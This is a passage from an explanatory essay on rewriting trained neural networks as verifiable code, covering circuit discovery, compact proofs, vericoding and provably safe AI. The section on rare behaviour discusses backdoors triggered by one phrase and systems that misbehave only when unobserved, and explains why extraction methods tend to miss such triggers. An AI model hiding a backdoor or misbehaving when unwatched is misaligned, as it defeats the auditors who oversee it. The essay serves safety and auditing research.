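All these measures depend on the inputs chosen. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing the inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks learned to compute the depth at each position and then attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent on strings with deeper nesting.

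Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer, either by keeping only the directions in which they varied most or by replacing each with the centre of its cluster. Both are common first steps in interpreting a network. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but did much worse than the original on new ones. With eight directions, it still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original had learned.

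A different simplification, which made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. The simplified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better and so would make the original look more reliable than it is.

They think the directions that vary most capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are often enough for familiar strings, but the network needs finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), shows the same effect in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

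Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often in the new languages, with the largest drop on predictions that require an exact procedure, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. Simplifying one head that copies earlier text reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in another language. Agreement did not clearly fall on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket to close. Choosing the simplification with more varied data might prevent some of these drops, but only for the kinds of input included in that data.

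### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a short, faithful program may not be the only one that explains a network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and others listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. Several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. Sun and Toneva point out that the problem remains if researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

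Méloux and others obtained this by exhaustive counting, which works only for tiny networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theorem for larger ones. The theorem assumes that features share dimensions and that the network scores its answer above the alternatives by some minimum margin. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with size that some circuits with few connections in common must produce almost the same final activations. Because of the margin, the small differences that remain don't change the answer. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, but not how common they are.

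Measurements on language models suggest that alternative circuits are common enough to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models, and finds that alternatives are frequent when a model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer when it is high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

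Studies disagree somewhat about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs for models of up to 1.4 billion weights and found circuits that looked different but were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both can be right, since changing the method may alter a circuit more than changing the inputs. This is a bigger problem for auditors than for most researchers, because if equally defensible methods lead to different statements about a network, a company could choose which one to file with a regulator.

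Two programs that agree on every input are equally good replacements for the network, but they differ in how well they predict what will happen when an engineer removes or edits part of it, as the example with nodes A and B shows.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

"Minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network that combines six signals by exclusive or:

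v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

The repeated signals cancel, so the output is x₂. Each circuit in the table also computes x₂.

| Kind of circuit | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | v₁ to v₅ | Removing some particular part (here v₁) breaks it |
| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | v₂, v₄ | Removing any group of parts breaks it |
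| Smallest possible | v₁ | No faithful circuit has fewer parts |

A method that deletes one part at a time can get stuck at v₁, v₂ and v₃, because deleting v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, even though deleting both does not.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on even one input is NP-complete. This means no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Keeping the network shallow does not help in general, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

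These theorems concern plain feed-forward networks in which every neuron counts as a separate part and removing a neuron means setting it to zero. They assume standard conjectures about computation. They also describe the worst case, so trained networks could be easier. Hadad and colleagues found circuits of provably minimum size in some runs, but their networks had only a few dozen parts to choose from. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against larger networks being easy.

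They also prove that an efficient algorithm can always find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input. This may explain why popular methods often return a useful circuit that later turns out to be larger than necessary or unfaithful on other inputs. The problem is harder for programs in a general-purpose language. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every possible set of outputs, so in practice "the shortest program" means the shortest one that a particular search has found.

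### When small errors add up

Extractors often replace a network piece by piece, and a high score for each piece can be misleading. If 100 parts are each right 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all of them are right on a given input is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a program has 100 parts that fail independently, each must be right about 99.9 per cent of the time for all of them to be right 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 such parts, each right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is about 1 in 23,000.

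It is a strong assumption that the parts fail independently. If all 100 parts fail on the same difficult 1 per cent of inputs, they are all right 99 per cent of the time. If each part fails on a separate 1 per cent, every input makes one of them fail. Measuring the parts separately cannot distinguish these cases, so the extractor has to test the assembled program.

A wrong part does not always lead to a wrong output, either. Later parts may not depend on the wrong value, or a threshold may remove the error, as when a ReLU turns any negative number into 0. Numerical errors can also cancel. If 100 parts each add a random error of typical size 1, with either sign equally likely, the total error is typically about 10, compared with about 100 if every error has the same sign. Cancellation may also have limited the damage when Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with imperfect programs.

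Errors can also grow from one component to the next, because an early mistake gives later components inputs unlike any they have handled before. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps in fidelity.

Further training can remove some accumulated error. After each replacement, the extractor adjusts the constants in the program, or the remaining weights, until the output improves. To restore fidelity, this training has to reward agreement with the network, not just correct answers. Even then, the adjusted parts may compensate for one another's errors. Average fidelity then rises, but causal agreement falls because the parts no longer do what their counterparts in the network did.

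### Whether to keep the network's mistakes

An auditor needs to predict what a network will do in use, most importantly its mistakes. A program that gives the right answer where the network gives a wrong one would make a dangerous network look safe. Mistakes are also evidence about the network's mechanism, as they were for Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. An explanation that predicts only correct answers is hard to distinguish from a description of the task.

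A program meant to replace the network has a different purpose, and copying the network's faults into it seems counterproductive. Omlin and Giles extracted state machines from networks that become unstable on long strings, and someone who wanted to classify such strings would have no reason to reproduce that instability. Mistakes also tend to be irregular, so the code needed to reproduce them can take up most of a faithful program and make the main procedure harder to see.

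Correcting a network's mistakes is difficult because it is hard to tell which outputs are mistakes. An output that does not fit a short rule may be noise or something the network learned from data, as with the slopes 0.98 and 1.03. Other software may also depend on the network's quirks, and past tests of the network do not apply to a program that behaves differently.

It is probably best to keep both the short program and a list of the inputs on which it differs from the network. Minimum description length already counts both. An auditor can study the list as a record of faults, and an engineer building a replacement can use the task's specification to decide which differences to accept. This is practical only if the list is short, and the list covers only inputs that somebody has tested.

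### Rare behaviour disappears first

Simplification removes whatever contributes least to the average score, so it often removes rare behaviour. Losing a behaviour that occurs on one input in 10,000 lowers fidelity by at most 0.01 percentage points. Pruning that minimizes average error will remove that behaviour to save a few connections, and methods that keep the directions of greatest variation may never include it. Friedman and colleagues cite similar results for compressed image classifiers, where pruning mainly harmed performance on a subset of examples that people also tend to find hard.

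Minimising description length can also leave a rare trigger out of the program. Identifying one exceptional output among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, but a rule that recognises one particular 20-bit trigger takes about 20. The shortest total description therefore omits the rule and puts the exception in a list of corrections, which extractors usually discard.

Safety researchers care about rare behaviour because its harm has little to do with its frequency. A backdoor may respond to a single phrase, and an attacker who knows the phrase can trigger it every time. A system could also behave badly only in the rare situation where it can do so unnoticed. If a program and a network agree on 10,000 random tests, they could still disagree on as many as 3 in 10,000 inputs, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A network that answers a million requests a day could then depart from its program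 up to 300 times a day.

Extractors can reduce the problem by weighting each input by how serious a mistake on it would be, as VIPER does. They can also report fidelity separately on dangerous or unusual inputs, so that a good average doesn't hide a bad result. Searching for inputs on which the program and network disagree is more efficient than random testing, as Weiss and colleagues' counterexamples showed. But people can weight an input or report on it separately only if they already suspect that it matters, and a search can miss a trigger that an attacker has hidden well.

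## What can be proved once a network has been rewritten

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every input, but someone first has to state exactly what it should establish.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, define a specification as a precondition on a function's inputs and a postcondition that relates its outputs to those inputs. For a function that sorts a list, the precondition could be that every item is a whole number. The postcondition would require the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

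This program satisfies both clauses:

```python
def insert(x, items):
    if not items or x <= items[0]:
        return [x] + items
    return [items[0]] + insert(x, items[1:])

def sort_list(items):
    if not items:
        return []
    return insert(items[0], sort_list(items[1:]))
```

The proof starts with `insert`. If `items` is in order and x is no larger than the first item, putting x in front keeps the list in order. Otherwise the first item stays where it is, and the same argument applies to the rest. `sort_list` is correct for an empty list. If it is correct for all lists of n numbers, it is also correct for lists of n + 1, because it sorts the last n and inserts the first in its place. It is therefore correct for lists of any length.

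A proof checker is software that tests whether each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. This checking is mechanical, even when the proof was very hard to find. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) puts the size of a checker at 300 lines of Python. Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, checks proofs with a small component called the kernel. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in November 2026 Lean's checker accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. Dafny, which Michaud and colleagues used for binary addition, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, instead rely on an automatic solver.

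People need to read the specification, even if they leave the proof to a checker. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, the checker would accept a proof that the function meets it even if the function always returns an empty list.

### A proof about the program or about the network

Michaud and colleagues' proof covers only their extracted Python program. That is enough if engineers discard the network, but if they keep using it, they also need a proof that the program and the network agree. The same applies to Bastani and colleagues' proof about their decision tree for playing Pong.

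There are only 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a computer could compare the network with the program on all of them. But it could just as easily compare the network's answers with the correct sums, without using the program.

When there are too many inputs to try, a proof that the network and the program agree has to bound the difference between their scores. Suppose the program gives the right answer a score of 8 and every other answer at most 5. If each of the network's scores is within 1 of the program's, the network gives the right answer at least 7 and the others at most 6, so it also chooses the right answer. For this to work, the program's margin between the right answer and the next best (here at least 3) has to be more than twice the largest possible difference between the network's scores and the program's (here 1).

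Measured fidelity supports a weaker conclusion. If a program is provably right on every input and agrees with the network on 95 per cent of random tests, the network is probably right on about 95 per cent of similar inputs, but the proof does not identify the inputs on which the network is wrong.

To prove that their circuits agree with image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network with a shared input. Verification software then looks near the chosen images for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that such software cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

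### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves statements about the network itself, using knowledge of its mechanism to shorten the proofs. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no feed-forward layers and about 8,300 weights. The models average 99.92 per cent accuracy.

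The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 41, 7 and 40, it gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 gets the highest score.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. Together they guarantee a minimum accuracy, or lower bound, for that network. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

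The simplest way to calculate the network's exact accuracy is to run it on all 16,777,216 inputs. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input 12, 41, 7, 40, the proof only has to check simpler inputs that keep 41 as the largest number and 40 as the last, and contain at most one of 12 and 7. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. If it fails on any of them, the proof has to count the original as wrong, even though the network may get it right. This method and the reuse of intermediate results make the proof about four million times shorter, but lower the guaranteed accuracy to 95.3 per cent.

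Some proofs are even shorter because they don't check every combination of three numbers. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
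| Two numbers, with a cruder error estimate for the path around the attention head | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The averaging step shows how knowledge of the mechanism helps. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number. If that number is 41, the first term is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. If it is 40, the first term is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. The sum is always at least 9, but a proof that minimizes each term separately gives a lower bound of only −1, because it uses 40 for the first term and 41 for the second. Moving the second term's average for each largest number into the first term makes the first term 10 in both cases and leaves a remainder of at least −1, so the proof gives a lower bound of 9. Researchers have to know which terms depend strongly on the same number to do this.

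### Why small errors weaken the guarantee

One table in the network determines how strongly each number attends to every other. The table's main pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 600 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with this pattern alone causes little error.

However, the table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix first. The errors were small, but the researchers did not know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case. This made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless.

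Random errors usually cancel in part, but a proof can rely on this only if it can show why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in a network. They suggest using arguments about typical cases instead, but these would not give certainty.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each network, they built an idealized version that follows their explanation exactly. The idealized version is symmetric, so one run checks it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They then used the same kind of margin argument as above to put an upper limit on how much the real network could differ from the idealized one. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20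 seconds for running every input.

The proofs guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of these failures reflected a flaw in the explanation, since inspection showed that 45 networks did not fit it. Proofs based on a rival explanation from earlier research guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, although causal interventions had not produced evidence against it. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof based on the same explanation might guarantee more.

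*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a feed-forward layer. It bounds the layer's error on all inputs, using a calculation whose size grows only in proportion to the number of weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. So far, researchers have tried compact proofs only on very small networks with exactly defined tasks.

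### Vericoding

Vericoding produces code that is proved to meet a specification, without examining a network's weights. A person writes the specification, and a language model writes both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models this way in *A benchmark for vericoding*. The models usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

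One vericoding task is to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to be a string of bits whose value is the sum of the two inputs' values. MIPS started from a trained network, but vericoding starts from a specification, and any program that meets it is acceptable. A language model that succeeds can write an addition program, but its own weights may add in a different way. Tegmark nevertheless sees vericoding as a way to get knowledge out of powerful networks, and proposes deploying only the proved code.

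In the November 2025 talk, Tegmark gave success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The first row below gives the best single model in each language.

| Date | Tasks | Dafny | Rust | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Short programs from several collections | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| February 2026 | 77 classical algorithms | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
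| August 2026 | The same 77 algorithms | Not tested | Not tested | 48.1% |
| August 2026 | 189 short programs (Verina) | Not tested | Not tested | 77.2% |
| August 2026 | Functions from 108 real software libraries | Not tested | Not tested | 22.2% |

The second row gives Gemini-3 Flash's result from *AlgoVeri* (2026), which argues that easy tasks had inflated the earlier rates. The last three rows are the best results from Li and colleagues, whose method has the model plan the program and the proof together. Li and colleagues also required suitably efficient algorithms, which may partly explain why the company Logical Intelligence (2026) could report a higher score for its own system, 100 per cent on Verina.

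Newer models have made proofs much easier to produce, at least when they are given the code as well as the specification. On VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust programs, GPT-5.5 had proved 13.95 per cent correct in a single attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 such programs. The model could revise its proofs after feedback from Lean, but 71 per cent passed the first official check. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Li and colleagues tested older models, so their figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

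### When nobody can write the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the harder part. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the description 92 per cent of the time but a correct specification only 48 per cent of the time. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals.

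Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by testing the specification itself. Li and colleagues deliberately changed the behaviour of real software, and their specifications rejected 98.6 per cent of the altered versions. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) counts a proved program as a success only if it also matches the original requirement. But these checks require a correct program or a clear requirement for comparison.

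People have no specification for many of the tasks they give to neural networks. A specification for face recognition would have to define, in terms of pixels, which photographs show a particular person. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is why developers train networks on examples. They could specify the right answers for 10,000 labelled photographs, but proving that a program meets this specification would establish no more than testing it on those photographs. Good advice is even harder to specify, because people disagree about what it is, and the same advice can help one person and harm another.

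The usual reply is that proofs of partial properties can still be useful. For example, a specification can require that small changes to a photograph never change the name a program returns, without defining a face. That property is useful to prove, but a program that returns the same name for every photograph also has it. For ordinary software, one can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, a fault that Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, says attackers often exploit. Li and colleagues' specifications require, among other things, that looking up a setting returns the value last stored for it.

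Some important parts of larger systems also have exact requirements. Nobody can fully specify a good messaging app, but its encryption protocol can be fully specified. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified Signal's encryption protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar job had taken three people five months. In the same report, Will Wilson, head of the software company Antithesis, warns that such proofs do not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

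Proving some partial properties doesn't require decompiling the network. If a network recommends doses of a medicine, a few lines of code can block any dose above a fixed maximum, and a proof about those lines holds whatever the network does. The proof guarantees that the system never recommends more than the maximum, but a lower dose may still be wrong for the patient.

An extracted program makes it easier to prove that a decision ignores a certain input. If a program for approving loans never reads the applicant's race, changing that entry cannot change the decision. In a trained network, race would usually have many small nonzero weights, and someone would have to prove that their effects never change the outcome. But the proof about the program would not show that its decisions are fair, because the program may use other inputs correlated with race, as Rudin suggested COMPAS might.

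## Whether frontier systems could be trained first and rewritten afterwards

The most ambitious proposal for decompilation is to train a frontier system in the usual way, rewrite it as ordinary code and run only the code. Its supporters agree that training is the best way to discover how to do many tasks, but they object to deploying the trained network because nobody can check how it works.

### Search, design and the case for combining them

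Engineers can produce a working system by design or by search. In design, they build it from parts with descriptions simple enough to rely on. A programmer who stores customer records in a database can think about rows and tables and ignore where the computer keeps each bit. If the system fails, its builders can check each part against its description. In search, a procedure tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. Training a neural network is a search, and it does not favour parts that anyone could describe, so developers have to rely mostly on tests.

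In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI systems first discover new algorithms and knowledge through search, then use them to design code that carries a proof that it meets its specification. A worldwide standard would ensure that powerful hardware runs only code with such a proof. AI may write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and people keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial.

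They argue that networks learn well because a small change to a weight changes the error slightly, so the training procedure can work out which way to adjust it, whereas a small change to a Python program usually breaks it, so a search through programs has no such guidance. But they say this advantage matters only during training: "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." After training, a network is just one way of organising a large parallel calculation, and they expect conventional software to do the same job with no loss of performance.

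The argument shows that a system does not have to remain a network, but it does not show that anyone could read the program that replaces it. A file of weights, together with a few hundred lines of code to multiply them, is already a program. The proposal requires a program whose parts people or proof tools can analyze separately, and whether one exists depends on what the network has learned.

In the November 2025 talk, Tegmark also conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. Cats can't write code, and people can write down a modest part of what they know, so a system close to superintelligence should be very good at exporting its knowledge. As an example, Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it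 rather than send Bengio up to steer.

Nobody has measured what share of their skills models can write down as programs. Goworek and colleagues' Breakout results suggest that models can write down more than before, since models released in September 2026 wrote far better programs than one released in November 2025. But the share could still shrink if the skills that models can't write down grow faster, just as people who write code well still can't write down how they recognise a face.

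### Decompiling, asking and searching

The code could come from the network's weights, from a description the network generates of what it has learned, or from a new search that doesn't use the weights. Success with one of these methods is weak evidence that the others would work.

Tegmark and Omohundro call the study of weights "artificial neuroscience" and propose giving the job to a second AI with full access to the first. This is the only route that aims to copy the network, so it is the only one from which an auditor can learn what the network itself would do. It has worked on small networks that each do one task and on parts of larger ones.

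The second route is to ask the model to write what it knows as code. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that human brains are also black boxes, yet scientists can express how objects move under gravity in symbols that a computer can use. They worry that only people can do this well. A model may therefore need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late to make AI safe. Even people can put only part of what they know into words, as Hendrycks and Hiscott discuss in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". For example, a driver often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next.

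The program a model gives as its answer may also use a different method from the one its weights carry out, as with the addition programs in vericoding. Such a program may be all an engineer needs, but it is no use for auditing the model.

The third route is to search for a program directly. According to learning theory, a modest number of examples is enough to identify a rule that fits into a short program, but there are far too many programs to try them all, as with formulas in symbolic regression. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, replaced exhaustive search with guesses from a language model. GPT-5 saw 100 labelled examples and proposed up to five Python programs. The researchers ran each program on another 100 examples, kept the one with the fewest errors and tested it on 10,000 more. They also trained three language model designs from scratch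 on the same 200 examples. The table shows accuracy on inputs of 100 symbols, where random guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Question about the input | Selected program | Best network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 100% | 52.2% |
| Is the number of 1s odd in ten unknown positions? | 100% | 51.3% |
| Are two kinds of bracket balanced? | 100% | 51.5% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 58.8% |
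| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| What is one bit of the SHA-256 code? | 50.1% | 51.0% |

The programs scored 100 per cent on ten of the 13 tasks. A second set of 100 examples is a strict check for frequent errors because GPT-5 did not see it. A program wrong on 4.5 per cent of inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of passing all 100. With five candidates, the chance that any program with an error rate this high passes is at most about 5 per cent. But a program wrong on one input in 10,000 would nearly always pass.

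More training did not help much. A smaller network trained on 100,000 examples fitted them perfectly but stayed near chance on new inputs for the ten-position task. Decompiling that network could not have recovered the rule, because the network had not learned it.

However, these tasks suit the method because they all have short programs, and GPT-5's training data presumably included most of the algorithms. For prime numbers, GPT-5 used the well-known Miller–Rabin test. SHA-256, a function that scrambles data, also has a short program, but its outputs give no clue to what that program is. On five ordinary tables of data, including one for predicting people's income, Singhal and colleagues report results comparable to those of standard methods. Direct search can find rules that training misses, but only if they are short and the language model can guess them.

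The same approach can replace a language model with a program. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote and revised Python programs to play 16 one-player text games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 using a high level of reasoning. They cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. The experiment left out two-player games, which are much harder to write as code because a player has to reason about an opponent.

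### What a trillion weights could hold

The size of frontier systems is one reason to doubt that a rewritten version would be readable. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights could hold

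3.6 × 10¹² bits ÷ 8 = 450 billion bytes, or 450 gigabytes.

The arithmetic is right, but it extrapolates from much smaller models. The largest model in the main capacity table had 6.9 million weights, and a trillion is about 145,000 times as many. The number of bits stored per weight also depends on the data and the training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments with invented biographies in which models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the capacity test with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

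| What the models memorized | Bits per weight | Equivalent for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 GB |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 125 GB |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 100 GB |

These figures estimate how much a model can memorize, not the length of its shortest faithful program. A model trained on real text can often use patterns instead of memorizing. Morris and colleagues found that once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less and generalized more. But if a model stores arbitrary facts, a faithful program has to store them too.

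Much of this content could go into a database, where its size would matter less. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's weights into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and those that handle language. A university's founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and reasoning cannot determine which is right. Procedures can shrink as model designs and training improve. Li cites an estimate that capability per weight doubles about every three and a half months. But on Li's test of 1,400 factual questions, newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size.

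Li does not measure how many weights each function uses, but one of the paper's comparisons allows a rough estimate. A 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on common benchmarks. The procedures needed for those benchmarks therefore fit into 7 billion weights, alongside whatever else the smaller model stores. At 3.6 bits per weight, the procedures take up at most about 3 gigabytes. That would be nearly 80 million lines of code at 40 characters per line, and someone reading a line every second for eight hours a day would need more than seven years to finish. The true figure could be far smaller, but the estimate shows that moving the facts elsewhere would not by itself make the rest readable.

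*HRM-Text* (2026) provides some evidence that reasoning can be separated from factual memory. It describes a compact model that is strong at mathematical reasoning but lacks the broad factual memory of larger models, and suggests connecting such a model to an external store of facts. The researchers have not yet built the combined system.

The division is also less clean than it sounds. A founding year fits in one database entry, but a language model also stores how rude a phrase sounds and which combinations of symptoms should worry a doctor. A table of billions of such associations would be easier to search than the weights, but it would explain little about how the system reaches a decision.

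### Tasks that may have no short program

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

People may also fail to write a program for other reasons, which weakens this inference. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) argues that many systems of hand-written rules failed because they took too much work to maintain. Each new rule fixed one case and broke another, until nobody dared delete anything. Weng had a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software, do the maintenance. On the Atari version of Breakout, its program's score rose from 387 points to 507, then 839, then 864, the maximum. The 387-point version never missed the ball but kept hitting it along the same path without reaching new bricks. The agent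 examined a video of the game, found the loop and added a rule to break it.

A later version got the maximum score from the screen image alone, finding the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours. This works because the ball in Breakout, unlike a pedestrian, always looks the same. Weng cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python that solves ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Atari programs in *Code to Control* depend on separate software that turns each image into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Astra's written networks recognised only half of handwritten digits, which also suggests that knowledge of how to recognise things in images is hard to write down.

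Judgement may be just as difficult. An experienced editor relies on many weak clues to decide that a paragraph is misleading, and a short list of rules will miss some cases. Long programs for such tasks exist, since the trained network is one, but it is not known whether any of them is much easier to understand than the network.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the attempt to explain networks part by part. They compare frontier models to the weather, which meteorologists do not try to predict by tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights to a paragraph. Any summary that short would also omit the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

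Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's answer, but a 2020 study found that the highlighted images barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. They prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthening or suppressing them.

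Defenders of rewriting trained systems think it is too early to give up. In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. He noted that AI can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people find hard to understand, and that interpretability research has begun to explain some of them. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that researchers can record every neuron and weight of an artificial network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. If Furman is right that training generally finds something like a program, the defenders have a reason to expect a readable result.

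Hendrycks and Hiscott's demand for an explanation that fits in a paragraph is too strict for this proposal. Nobody can hold a whole operating system in mind, but programmers still work on it one module at a time. Complete access to the weights also helps, although it makes a network easy to measure without making it simple. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about unusual cases is much stronger, because simplification tends to remove rare behaviour first. A rewrite short enough to understand could work well on ordinary inputs and fail on the unusual ones that safety engineers care about.

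### Readable lines in an unreadable program

A program may be hard to understand as a whole even if every line is clear. Weng measures how hard a program is to change by how many rules, states and tests a programmer must consider at once. A 500-line program split into separate modules may be easy to maintain, while an 80-line program in which every line affects every other may be nearly impossible to maintain. In Weng's experiments, one program scored 400 points in the game Montezuma's Revenge by carrying out 86 fixed moves. Anyone can read the list of moves, but it contains no strategy that would help if the game changed.

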